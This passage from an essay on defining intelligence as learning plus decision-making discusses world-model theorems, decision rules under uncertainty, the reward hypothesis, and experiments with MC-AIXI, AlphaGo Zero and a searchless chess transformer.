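AIQI still learns from data and usually takes the action with the highest expected value, so it fits the learning-plus-decision definition. Unlike AIXI, it doesn't separate what is likely from what is good, because the returns it learns to predict already combine the two. An expected return of 0.5 could mean a certain small reward or an even chance of a large one. AIQI's predicted probabilities distinguish those cases, but they don't describe what happens in the environment to produce either.

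Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that predictions and actions can also come from a single model. Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients. Sixty had treatment A and 40 had treatment B, and 30 patients in each group recovered. A model that predicts treatments and outcomes together contains the chance that a doctor gives B (40%), which is a policy, and the chance of recovery after B (75%), which is a simple world model. It also contains the chance that a recovered patient had B (50%). Zhu points out that language models may learn all these kinds of prediction from the same training, because text describes both actions and their results.

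Under a structural reading, it is hard to say which part of this model learns and which part decides. However, the 40% only describes what doctors did. Choosing the better treatment still requires comparing 75% with 50%, so a single model can contain everything needed for a decision and still not make a good one.

### Finding a world model in an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from what an agent can achieve, not how it works. Their agent receives a goal and returns actions. A goal may be a sequence, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal up to some depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment has a finite number of states. The agent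 can see which state the environment is in and can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of each action's outcomes never change.

Richens and colleagues prove that an outsider can estimate those probabilities, within some error, by watching which action the agent chooses for different goals, without seeing the agent's internal workings.

A robot can push a door that opens 70% of the time. The outsider doesn't know that figure and offers the robot a goal that involves raising one arm and then pushing the door ten times. If the robot raises its left arm, it meets the goal if the door opens at most k times. If it raises its right arm, the door must open more than k times. The arm it raises shows which outcome it is aiming for. The outsider repeats the offer with different values of k.

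| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right arm |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right arm |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left arm |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left arm |

With 10 pushes, a perfect robot switches arms at k = 7. The method subtracts a half from k and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 0.65. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at k = 70 and the estimate is 0.695. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole world model.

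An imperfect robot reveals a little less. If it need only succeed half as often as possible, it could raise either arm at k = 6 or k = 7, but it must still choose correctly at 5 and 8. The estimate then lies between 0.55 and 0.75. In general, for a true probability p and goals up to depth n, Richens and colleagues show that

error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

A hundred pushes make a goal of depth 201, because each push takes two steps and raising an arm takes one. For the door, the bound is 0.046 for a perfect robot and 0.145 for one that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate. With 10,000 pushes, the second bound would fall to 0.0145. An agent that can handle very long goals must therefore know its environment well, even if it often fails. It may still know little about very rare events, since a small error can be large compared with a tiny probability.

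The theorem has an exception for agents that look only one step ahead. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Button A is the right choice whether A works 90% of the time and B 80%, or A works 2% of the time and B 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. The doctor's card, which covers one goal and two patients, is also outside the theorem.

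Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With more training, the agents could handle longer goals and the average error in the recovered model fell from about 0.16 to 0.03. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. But all the agents had learned explicit world models and planned with them, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents designed without a world model contain one.

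*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the whole state and agents that choose at random, though the estimates for random agents are less precise. Agents therefore can't avoid learning about their environment by randomising.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent that considers only the current state and the goal cannot maintain any fixed success rate as goals become deeper. Such an agent may know some parts of its world precisely and be quite wrong about others. For example, a shopping agent may have to understand the login page but not the pages it never uses. Lu and colleagues guarantee an accurate estimate only for transitions that pass a test of the agent's choices. The test requires the true probability as an input, so people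 can use it to check whether an agent knows what they already know, but not to learn anything new about the world.

### Explicit and implicit models

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents", while Kim and Lee conclude that optimal behaviour doesn't require an explicit world model. Both can be right, because Kim and Lee describe what a designer has to build into an agent, and Richens and colleagues describe what someone can work out from the finished agent's choices.

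AIQI could satisfy both descriptions. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't apply to it directly, because AIQI pursues a single reward and doesn't accept goals. But suppose its environment kept announcing goals like the robot's, short enough that the delayed reward still mattered, and rewarded each success. If AIQI came close enough to the best possible return, it would have to switch arms at about the right value of k, and an outsider could estimate from this how often the door opens. AIQI would have represented only the returns that followed from raising each arm, not the door as such.

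"Contain" therefore has a weak meaning in this theorem. A giant table with a good action for every goal and history would also contain a world model, because its entries would switch at the same points. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning. They also take their result as a reason to build agents with explicit models, but the theorem alone doesn't support that. It shows that the agent has to acquire the information, not that any particular way of storing it is best.

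The learning-plus-decision definition can therefore describe what a system does without describing how it is organized internally. A network that plays a game well without searching ahead and an agent whose predictions and values nobody can separate are not counterexamples to the functional reading. The structural reading would exclude many such systems, and it is hard to see why a definition of intelligence should exclude them if they perform as well in every circumstance as systems with separate parts.

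### Whether "as if" descriptions are too cheap

The functional reading may be too broad, because almost anything behaves as if it were maximising something. A stone acts optimally if its utility is highest when it stays still, and so does an agent that chooses at random if it is indifferent between all outcomes. Richens and colleagues point out that the beliefs in Savage's theorem need not reflect anything the agent has learned about the world.

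They make a similar complaint about the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that any controller of a system must be a model of it. They say the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller responds to each state in a fixed way. A controller that does the same thing in every state could meet that condition, and it would be strange to call it a model of anything.

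Some "as if" descriptions, however, rule out nearly all behaviour. The robot faces eleven offers, with k from 0 to 10, and can raise either arm each time, which gives 2,048 possible patterns of choice. Only one is optimal for a door that opens 70% of the time. If the robot need only succeed at half the best possible rate, four patterns are acceptable, and choosing at random would produce one of them about once in 500 attempts. These figures cover one door and one action, while the theorem requires comparable success throughout the environment. The stone, by contrast, fits its description only because somebody chose its utility after seeing what it did.

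This reply is convincing when the goals are known in advance. If they aren't, an observer has to infer both beliefs and goals from the same behaviour, and many combinations fit. The robot might raise its left arm because it thinks the door rarely opens, or because it prefers to. Richens and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the agent its goals, which is reasonable for a machine that follows instructions but much less so for an animal.

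Structure also still matters under this reply, because agents with different structures can behave differently when circumstances change. Suppose the hospital starts to care about short stays as well as cures. A doctor with separate estimates of how each treatment affects recovery and length of stay can recalculate, while one who has only counted cures needs new data. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. If pressure and a gauge always move together in a factory, an agent can plan well there without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know once somebody tampers with the gauge. A functional definition that includes such changes therefore excludes more designs than one that doesn't.

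## What decision theory takes as given

To calculate an expected utility, someone must first list the available actions and the ways the world might be, and give each outcome a value. This was easy in the examples so far because the doctor had two treatments and counted cures, and the robot at the door received its goals from outside. One objection to the learning-plus-decision definition is that specifying the actions, possibilities and values is the hardest part of intelligence and the rest is fairly routine.

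The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski make this objection in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025, revised 2026). In decision theory, the state space is the set of ways the world might be that a decision maker takes into account. The theory deals with "known unknowns", the possibilities already in that set, but offers no help with possibilities that nobody has thought of.

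### Rational rules that disagree

Reasonable rules can recommend different actions even when all the lists are complete. Suppose there are three actions and two possible states.

| Action | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Average at equal odds | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 4.5 | 2 | 3 |

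Expected utility with equal odds picks the first action. The maximin rule picks the action whose worst payoff is highest, which is the second. Regret is the gap between an action's payoff and the best payoff available in the same state, so the second action has a regret of 6 in state 1. The minimax-regret rule picks the action whose largest regret is smallest, which is the third.

The disagreement goes beyond the odds. If state 1 has a probability below 0.4, the second action has the highest expected payoff, and above 0.4 the first does. At exactly 0.4 all three tie. No probabilities give the third action the highest expected payoff on its own, yet it is the only one whose payoff is never more than 3 below the best available in whichever state occurs.

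Savage criticised maximin as too pessimistic and suggested minimax regret instead. But minimax regret can depend on options the decision maker would not choose. Removing the second action lowers both the best payoff in state 2 and the first action's largest regret to 2, so the rule selects the first action instead of the third. Expected utility avoids this dependence but requires probabilities, which the decision maker may have no good basis for choosing.

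Dominitz and Manski prefer minimax regret for many statistical decisions, but they don't regard any of these rules as more intelligent than the others. They see general agreement only that an agent should avoid dominated actions, where some other action does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The learning-plus-decision definition requires expected utility, so it seems to exclude an agent that learns well and consistently applies maximin. A defender could allow any reasonable rule, but the definition would then be less specific about what an intelligent agent does.

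### Choosing the state space

Dominitz and Manski suggest that intelligence is a general ability to specify a realistic state space. They do not count computing the answers in the table as intelligence. They regard an abacus or a calculator as only a device that people use, even though it is faster than a person at arithmetic.

A decision maker who wrongly leaves out state 2 will think the first action dominates the others, and may end up with nothing. Manski calls such unfounded confidence "incredible certitude". The opposite mistake, which Dominitz and Manski call nihilism, is to ignore credible information and treat too much as possible. Suppose a fourth action pays 3 in both states, so the second action dominates it. If the decision maker adds a far-fetched third state in which the fourth action pays 5 and the second pays nothing, the fourth becomes the maximin choice.

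They admit that this moves the vagueness from "intelligence" to "realistic". Probabilities can't easily remove the vagueness, because they must add up to 1 within whatever state space someone has chosen. Adding a new possibility to the space reduces the total probability of the old ones, whether or not adding it was sensible. Their definition is therefore incomplete as an operational definition.

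Defining intelligence as the ability to specify a problem is probably too narrow. The rules of chess supply the legal moves, the possible positions and the value of winning, so nearly all the difficulty lies in the calculation, yet people still think that playing chess well takes intelligence. Specifying the problem may still be an important part of intelligence that the learning-plus-decision definition neglects.

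### Data that never arrive

Missing data show why the state space matters even to an agent with unlimited observations. Suppose a doctor gives treatment B to a great many patients, 70% of them return for a check-up, and 60% of those who return are cured. If m is the unknown cure rate among the rest, the overall rate is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × m = 0.42 + 0.3m.

Since m can be anything from 0 to 1, the true rate lies between 0.42 and 0.72. The interval's width, 0.30, is the share of patients whose outcomes are missing. Treating another million patients would not narrow it if 30% of their outcomes were also missing. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning one that does not shrink as the sample grows.

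If treatment A cures half its patients, the doctor can never tell from these data which treatment is better. Someone who thinks every value of m is equally likely, regardless of what happened to the patients who returned, will always estimate B's cure rate at 0.57. The prior about the absent patients matters as much after a million patients as it did at the start, whereas 100 patients were enough to make the prior nearly irrelevant when the doctor saw every outcome.

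The doctor could narrow the interval by collecting a different kind of data, such as by visiting patients who didn't return, or by making an assumption. If outcomes are missing at random, absent patients do as well as the others and the rate is exactly 0.6. A weaker assumption, that the two groups' cure rates differ by at most 0.1, gives a range from 0.57 to 0.63. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. Patients might stay away because they feel well or because they are too ill to travel, so the right assumption depends on facts about them that can't be learned from the cure rates.

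The problem can be extreme in election polls. In a May 2024 poll that Dominitz and Manski discuss, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. With no assumption about those who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

Treatment records always have such gaps, because nobody can see how a patient would have done on the treatment they didn't get. In the hospital where 60 patients had treatment A and 40 had B, with 30 recoveries in each group, the recovery rate if everyone had B could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. For A it could be from 30% to 70%. Comparing B's observed recovery rate of 75% with A's 50% is safe only if the two groups were alike to begin with. Defenders of the learning-plus-decision definition have a fairly good reply, which is that an agent that can act can also assign treatments at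 random. But patients may refuse a treatment or drop out, and Dominitz and Manski point out that ideal trials are rare.

Dominitz and Manski doubt that current machine learning will do better than people at finding credible assumptions. The published methods they found mostly fill in missing values as if the gaps were random, and they reject the common belief that recording more facts about each person generally makes that assumption safer. These are reasonable criticisms of the methods, but weak evidence about what AI systems can do. The bound applies equally to people and machines, and a researcher's default method for repairing a dataset is little guide to whether a general AI system could reason well about why particular patients stayed away. Dominitz and Manski do allow that AI might someday find an approach that people cannot now imagine.

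### Whether a universal prior fills the gap

Hutter answers that nobody needs to specify a state space, because Solomonoff's prior already includes every computable hypothesis. Dominitz and Manski reject this because the prior favours simple hypotheses. They object that "simplicity" is vague, that people interpret it very differently, and that nature contains both simple things, such as particles, and complex ones, such as the galaxies they form. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Statistical learning theory offers a defence of Occam's razor, but they note that this defence doesn't assume that the truth is simple.

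The charge of vagueness is weak against Hutter, because once someone has chosen a programming language, program length defines simplicity precisely. The example of the galaxies adds little to the charge, since a short program can produce a very complicated result. A stronger objection is that the preference for simplicity lacks a foundation. An agent has to favour some hypotheses in order to learn anything, but that doesn't show that it should favour the short ones.

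Missing data also expose a gap in the mathematical case for the prior. Solomonoff's guarantee covers only predictions of data that eventually arrive, so an agent may never correct a wrong belief about patients who don't return. "Absent patients are like the others" is a short rule, so an agent that prefers short rules could settle on 0.6 for reasons unrelated to the patients. AIXI only has to predict its own observations and rewards, so unlike a doctor, it has no reason to care about patients who are never heard from again.

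### Small worlds and bounded rationality

Savage knew that his theory assumed a complete list of possibilities, and thought it "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory beyond what he called a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the distinction with two proverbs Savage used: in a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large world you can't cross some bridges until you come to them. Mareile Drechsler, in a thesis on Savage's theory, identifies three kinds of uncertainty that don't fit a small world: ambiguity about probabilities, uncertainty about the options, and uncertainty about the state space.

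In the 1950s, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon raised the related concern that people can't compute the best choice in most real problems. He proposed that they look for one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. He called rationality within such limits bounded rationality. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, ask when a limited agent's picture of the world is still adequate for a particular decision.

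Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, thinks that satisficing makes more sense for choosing a model than for choosing an action within one. In one of his examples, an agency considering whether to deepen a village well estimates the cost of drilling and a stronger pump, and the effect of more water on local prices. Then someone realises that the deeper well could lower the water table under neighbouring villages. This adds possible states that the agency had overlooked and a new option, paying for a groundwater survey first.

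Hammond describes a procedure for such cases. After each decision, the agent discards the possibilities that are no longer open, enriches what remains of its model, and makes the best decision in the enriched model. He considers the first and last steps routine, at least in simple models. Where the agent has to stop looking ahead, it estimates how good that position is, as chess programs do. It can then maximise expected value as usual, without listing everything that might ever happen.

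This preserves most of the decision half of the definition, but how good the decision is depends heavily on the estimates. A chess program can improve its estimates over millions of games, whereas the agency may be able to deepen the well only once. Hammond's procedure also doesn't explain how someone comes to think of the neighbours' water.

Once someone has thought of a new possibility, there are rules for revising the probabilities of the old ones. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) discusses reverse Bayesianism, a rule introduced by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. It keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities fixed, but it doesn't determine the probability of the new one. If the agency had given success a probability of 0.75 and failure 0.25, and now gives the new possibility 0.2, the old ones become 0.6 and 0.2, so success is still three times as likely as failure.

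### Finding what is relevant

A large world contains far more than any agent can examine. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that even chess, with about 30 moves available at each of 60 turns, has roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. In AI, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes first described a version of this difficulty called the frame problem, which is how a program can deal efficiently with all the facts that an action leaves unchanged. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) recounts how the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor broadened this technical problem into the question of how a mind selects what to think about.

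Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that no algorithm can fully capture the ability to find what is relevant. The features that might matter don't form a definite set, so nobody can list them all for an algorithm to search. Relevant features also have no property in common, since the water table matters to someone digging a well but hardly at all to someone choosing a pump's colour. If an agent treats choosing what to consider as another search problem, it has to limit that search too, and so on without end.

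In their view, Simon's rules of thumb don't solve this, because an agent must recognise what kind of problem it faces before it can pick a suitable rule, and that already requires a sense of what is relevant. They conclude that organisms do something algorithms can only partly imitate, and that cognition is not fundamentally computational.

People who think computation is enough have several replies. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) stops the regress by accepting that reasoning at the highest level will not be optimal and that the reasoner has to take a chance at some point. White (2008), in *Causality, Modality, and Explanation*, addresses a similar argument by Fodor and finds that it depends on assumptions about logical form that some formal theories don't share. *Realize What Matters* (2026) translates the theory of relevance realisation that Jaeger and colleagues use into computational principles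 for organising large amounts of text, which suggests that at least part of the theory can guide how a program is designed.

The regress argument probably proves less than Jaeger and colleagues want. It gives good reason to doubt that any perfect general method exists for finding what matters, but organisms don't have one either. Evolution gave them senses and drives that direct their attention before any reasoning starts, and a designer or a training process can do something similar for a machine. Jaeger and colleagues object that an algorithm's framework always comes from outside, but much of a newborn animal's does too. They would reply that the animal keeps remaking itself and its goals to stay alive.

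Still, neither Bayes' rule nor expected utility explains how the agency came to consider the water table. This is a serious omission if the definition is meant to explain intelligence or how to build it. It matters less on a functional reading, because an agent that acted well in enough large worlds would have to be good at finding what was relevant, by whatever means.

### When one reward is enough

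Relevance also depends on what an agent wants, and decision theory takes that as given too. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. If that is true, and intelligence is the computational part of achieving goals, as McCarthy defined it, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

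In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when that hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among prospects, where a prospect is a possible history or a lottery over several histories. For the hypothesis to hold, the preferences must satisfy five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
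| Completeness | Any two prospects are ranked or tied | Seeking justice and mercy with no way to compare them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects equally with a third doesn't change their ranking | Earning the most money within a limit on average risk |
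| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B | Putting any gain in safety above every gain in speed |
| Temporal indifference | A given first step scales all differences between later histories by one factor, from 0 to 1 | Wanting a second payment to balance out the first |

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences can be expressed as rewards that depend only on the agent's latest experience if and only if they meet five conditions. The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which guarantee a utility for each whole history. The fifth allows the agent to collect that utility piece by piece as rewards.

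The reward also needs a discount factor, which may differ for each experience. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) similarly finds that total reward may not be enough and that the agent may need a second signal to multiply later rewards. Describing the reward as "a single number" is therefore a slight simplification.

Some ordinary goals violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants as many fares as possible, provided that the average chance of an accident is at most 1%. Plan A brings 5 fares at a risk of 1%, and plan B brings 10 fares at 2%, so the company must choose A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the taxi follows the plan or stays parked. Plan A then averages 2.5 fares at 0.5%, and plan B averages 5 fares at 1%. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers B. Independence rules out this reversal because the same coin toss applies to both plans.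 The company could instead put a penalty on risk, but the penalty that produces the behaviour it wants may change with the available plans.

A dislike of variation can break the fifth condition. Suppose an agent gets 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second payment of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5, but the total varies. Choosing the opposite of the first payment always gives a total of 1. An agent that dislikes variation strongly enough will choose the opposite, so it must remember the first payment. Bowling and colleagues point out that letting the reward depend on the earlier payment solves this particular problem.

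Critics also doubt that people's and animals' goals meet the conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals that can't be compared or measured on one scale. According to *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), a fixed formula can combine several drives, such as hunger and thirst, but drives that work as minimum requirements break independence, much as the taxi company's limit does. In response to a related worry about human irrationality, Bowling and colleagues say that people's goals may be consistent even when their behaviour is not.

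Giving a reward of 1 for the desired action in each situation and −1 for anything else makes the hypothesis true for almost any fixed behaviour. But whoever writes that reward already knows what the agent should do. The theorem is more useful because it starts from preferences and leaves the agent to work out how to satisfy them, though it doesn't explain where the preferences come from.

### AIXI with other utilities

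In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's total reward with a utility assigned to each whole history of actions and observations. The utility function must be continuous, which roughly means that events further in the future make less and less difference. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t. Pressing at step 2 gives 0.5 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99, so it is always better to wait, but an agent that waits forever gets 0.

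The extension also requires a choice about how to interpret hypotheses that stop making predictions. Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture produce a few observations and then stop, so the probabilities of what comes next add up to less than 1. The missing probability could represent the agent's death, but Wyeth and Hutter think it is equally natural to treat it as ignorance about what will happen. Under one rule for handling ignorance, the agent considers every way of filling in the missing probability and assumes the worst.

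In one of their examples, a safe button always gives a reward of 1. A risky button gives 2, but half the time it gives nothing and the predictions end. The first reward has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. Always pressing the safe button is worth 1. If the end of predictions means death, always pressing the risky one is worth 2/3, so the agent prefers the safe button. If it means ignorance, and the agent believes that every reward is either 1 or 2, it assumes the worst case, which is a reward of 1 in every later cycle. Always pressing the risky button is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers that instead. If a reward of 0 were also possible, the two readings would agree again.

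Assuming the worst is the maximin rule, applied this time to probabilities. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for the death reading, and add that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. So rational rules still conflict within AIXI, even though a universal prior might have seemed to avoid this.

The new utilities depend only on what the agent does and observes, so what happens to patients who never return to the doctor still can't affect them. A designer could include an estimate of those outcomes, but would have to make an assumption about the missing data.

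## Experiments on systems that learn and decide

Engineers have built many systems with one part that predicts and another that chooses actions. They can weaken or replace one part, leave the other alone, and measure how performance changes. These experiments show how much each part contributes to success at particular tasks, but they can't settle what "intelligence" means.

### A computable version of AIXI

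AIXI can't run on any computer, so Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, replaced each of its two halves, which they call "learning" and "planning", with a method that needs less computation. This division makes their agent, MC-AIXI, an unusually direct test of the definition.

The learner uses context tree weighting. It turns observations and rewards into bits and predicts each bit from the ones just before it. Each hypothesis is a tree that specifies how far back to look. One tree might use only the last bit if that was a 1, but the last two bits if it was a 0. For each such context, the learner counts what came next. After s ones in n cases, it estimates the chance of another 1 as (s + 1/2)/(n + 1), which is almost the doctor's formula.

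There are 5 trees that use at most the last two bits, 26 for three bits and 458,330 for five. In five of the nine test games, MC-AIXI's trees could use up to the last 96 bits, so there were too many trees to list. Context tree weighting still calculates the exact weighted average of their predictions, because it reuses calculations for branches that the trees have in common. It gives smaller trees more weight, which keeps AIXI's preference for simplicity but drops nearly all of AIXI's hypotheses. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

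The planner also faces too many possibilities to check them all. In one game, the agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a particular corner. With four moves and two possible rewards at each step, an exact search 12 steps ahead would have to compare 8¹² sequences, or about 69 billion. MC-AIXI instead uses a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates 500 futures, using the learned model to generate the results of each move. Most of the simulations follow moves that have done well so far, and a few follow moves it has hardly tried.

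Unlike AIXI, MC-AIXI needs a separate rule for exploration, because its planner looks only a few steps ahead and so usually misses the later benefits of new information. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent sometimes act at random while it was learning. In a game called Tiger, the chance of a random action started at 99% and was still 36% after 10,000 steps.

In the game Tiger, one door hides gold and the other a tiger. Finding the gold earns 10 points and finding the tiger loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After one report, opening the door that seems safe has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two reports that agree, the chance of being right is 97% and the expected reward is about 6.7. To play well, an agent must therefore update its beliefs correctly and weigh possible gains against losses. The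 MC-AIXI agent also had to learn the rules, and it came close to the best possible score.

Veness and colleagues tested what the planner added by keeping the learned model and replacing the planner with a simpler one. The simpler planner also simulates futures after each possible first action, but assumes every later action will be random. Both planners ran the same number of simulations. The table gives the average reward per step.

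| Game | Full planner | Simpler planner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger with a chair | 3.97 | −0.97 | 4.94 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| Noughts and crosses | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 1.11 | 0.01 |
| Maze with four cells | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Simplified poker | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

The choice of planner made a large difference in only one game, the version of Tiger with a chair. In this game, the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting down, must stand up before opening a door, and gets a reward of 30 for the gold. The simpler planner evaluates standing up as if the agent will then open a door at random, for an average reward of −35, even when the tiger's location is certain, so it never rates standing up as worthwhile. The simpler planner's score is close to −1, which is what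 an agent would get by listening forever.

Veness and colleagues thought the other games showed little difference because they depended more on learning an accurate model than on planning several steps ahead. Near-perfect play took 5 million steps of experience and a tenth of a second of search per move in simplified poker, compared with 50,000 steps and 12.6 seconds per move in Tiger with a chair. How much learning and planning each matter depends heavily on the task, so no single experiment can show which is more important to intelligence.

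The ninth game was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. It has about 10⁶⁰ possible states, and nobody knows the best way to play. MC-AIXI learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, though not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Its score rose with more experience and with more search. In a further experiment, Veness and colleagues replaced the random moves in the simulated futures with predictions of the agent's own moves, which clearly improved its play in the cheese maze. Self-AIXI later developed this idea much further.

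### Go with and without search

David Silver, who worked on MC-AIXI, later led the development of AlphaGo Zero, a system that plays the board game Go. Like MC-AIXI, it combines learning with Monte Carlo tree search, but its learner is a neural network. For each position, the network gives every move a probability and estimates who will win. The search uses these estimates to examine possible continuations and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.

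AlphaGo Zero used search for training as well as for choosing moves. It started from random play, knowing only the rules, and played against itself. After each batch of games, the training process adjusted the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen and the eventual winner. The improved network then made the next searches better. Google DeepMind (2017) announced that AlphaGo Zero had won 100 games to 0 against an earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion.

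The developers also rated a player that used only the network and always chose its most probable move. On their Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search, five seconds per move | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
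| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Search during play therefore added 2,130 points. Without it, a network from the strongest system in the table played slightly worse than the weakest earlier version of AlphaGo. This is strong evidence that planning helps. But the network learned by imitating moves that search had found, so its rating of 3,055 reflects search as well as learning, and the comparison measures only what further search adds after training.

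Another comparison showed that predicting experts' moves is a different goal from winning. The developers trained a second network of the same design on records of human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught system beat it within 24 hours of starting to train.

AlphaGo Zero did not have to learn how its environment worked, because its search used the rules of Go to determine the result of each move. DeepMind's later system MuZero learned its own model of the game and played about as well as its predecessor. MuZero therefore fits the learning-plus-decision definition more closely.

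### Strong chess without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, that plays chess without searching through possible replies. The network has 270 million adjustable numbers. It estimates the value of each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this, since most of the positions it faced had never appeared in its training data.

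The network's performance doesn't clearly show that good decisions can be made without planning, because the network learned from the judgements of Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches far ahead. Its training data contained 15 billion move values from 10 million games. A single computer would have needed about 8,864 days to calculate them, or about a twentieth of a second of searching for each value.

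The planning therefore took place before the game, much as it did for the doctor who followed a card. Unlike the card, the network can apply what it learned to positions that Stockfish never evaluated for it. Its success shows that a learner can absorb the results of planning, but leaves open whether a system could play this well if no planning had occurred anywhere. Similarly, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), one of the chess program Leela's networks plays at grandmaster level without search, but learned from games in which search chose the moves.

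The chess transformer learned from Stockfish's values but lacks some of Stockfish's strength. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) calls it a remarkably good approximation of Stockfish but says that a perfect copy is still out of reach. *Stop Regressing* (2024) narrowed the gap by changing how the network represents values during training. Its version, also trained on Stockfish's values, solved chess puzzles about as well as AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, did with 400 simulations per move.

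*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish was rated 3,652 and Leela with search 3,444 on a list of computer players in April 2026. These ratings come from a different group of opponents, so they can't be compared directly with the Lichess rating of 2,895. A searching engine can also spend longer on a difficult position, whereas the transformer does the same amount of calculation for each move it evaluates. Ratings only partly reflect this practical advantage.

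### How language models fit the two halves

Language models go through several kinds of training, which correspond only roughly to learning and deciding. The first, pretraining, teaches a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. If the model gives the actual next token a probability p, its loss is −log₂ p bits, so the loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 10 bits for 1/1,024. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average loss.

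Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, explain why this can produce something close to Bayesian learning. Suppose each training sequence lists the cures and failures of one treatment, and the treatments' success rates follow the doctor's uniform prior. A network then gets the lowest average loss by making the same predictions as the doctor, such as a 2/3 chance that the treatment works again after one cure.

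Such a network learns in two ways. During training, its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, change slowly over millions of sequences. After training, the weights are fixed, but its predictions still change as it reads a new sequence. The network has learned the procedure for updating its predictions, just as the chess transformer learned the results of search.

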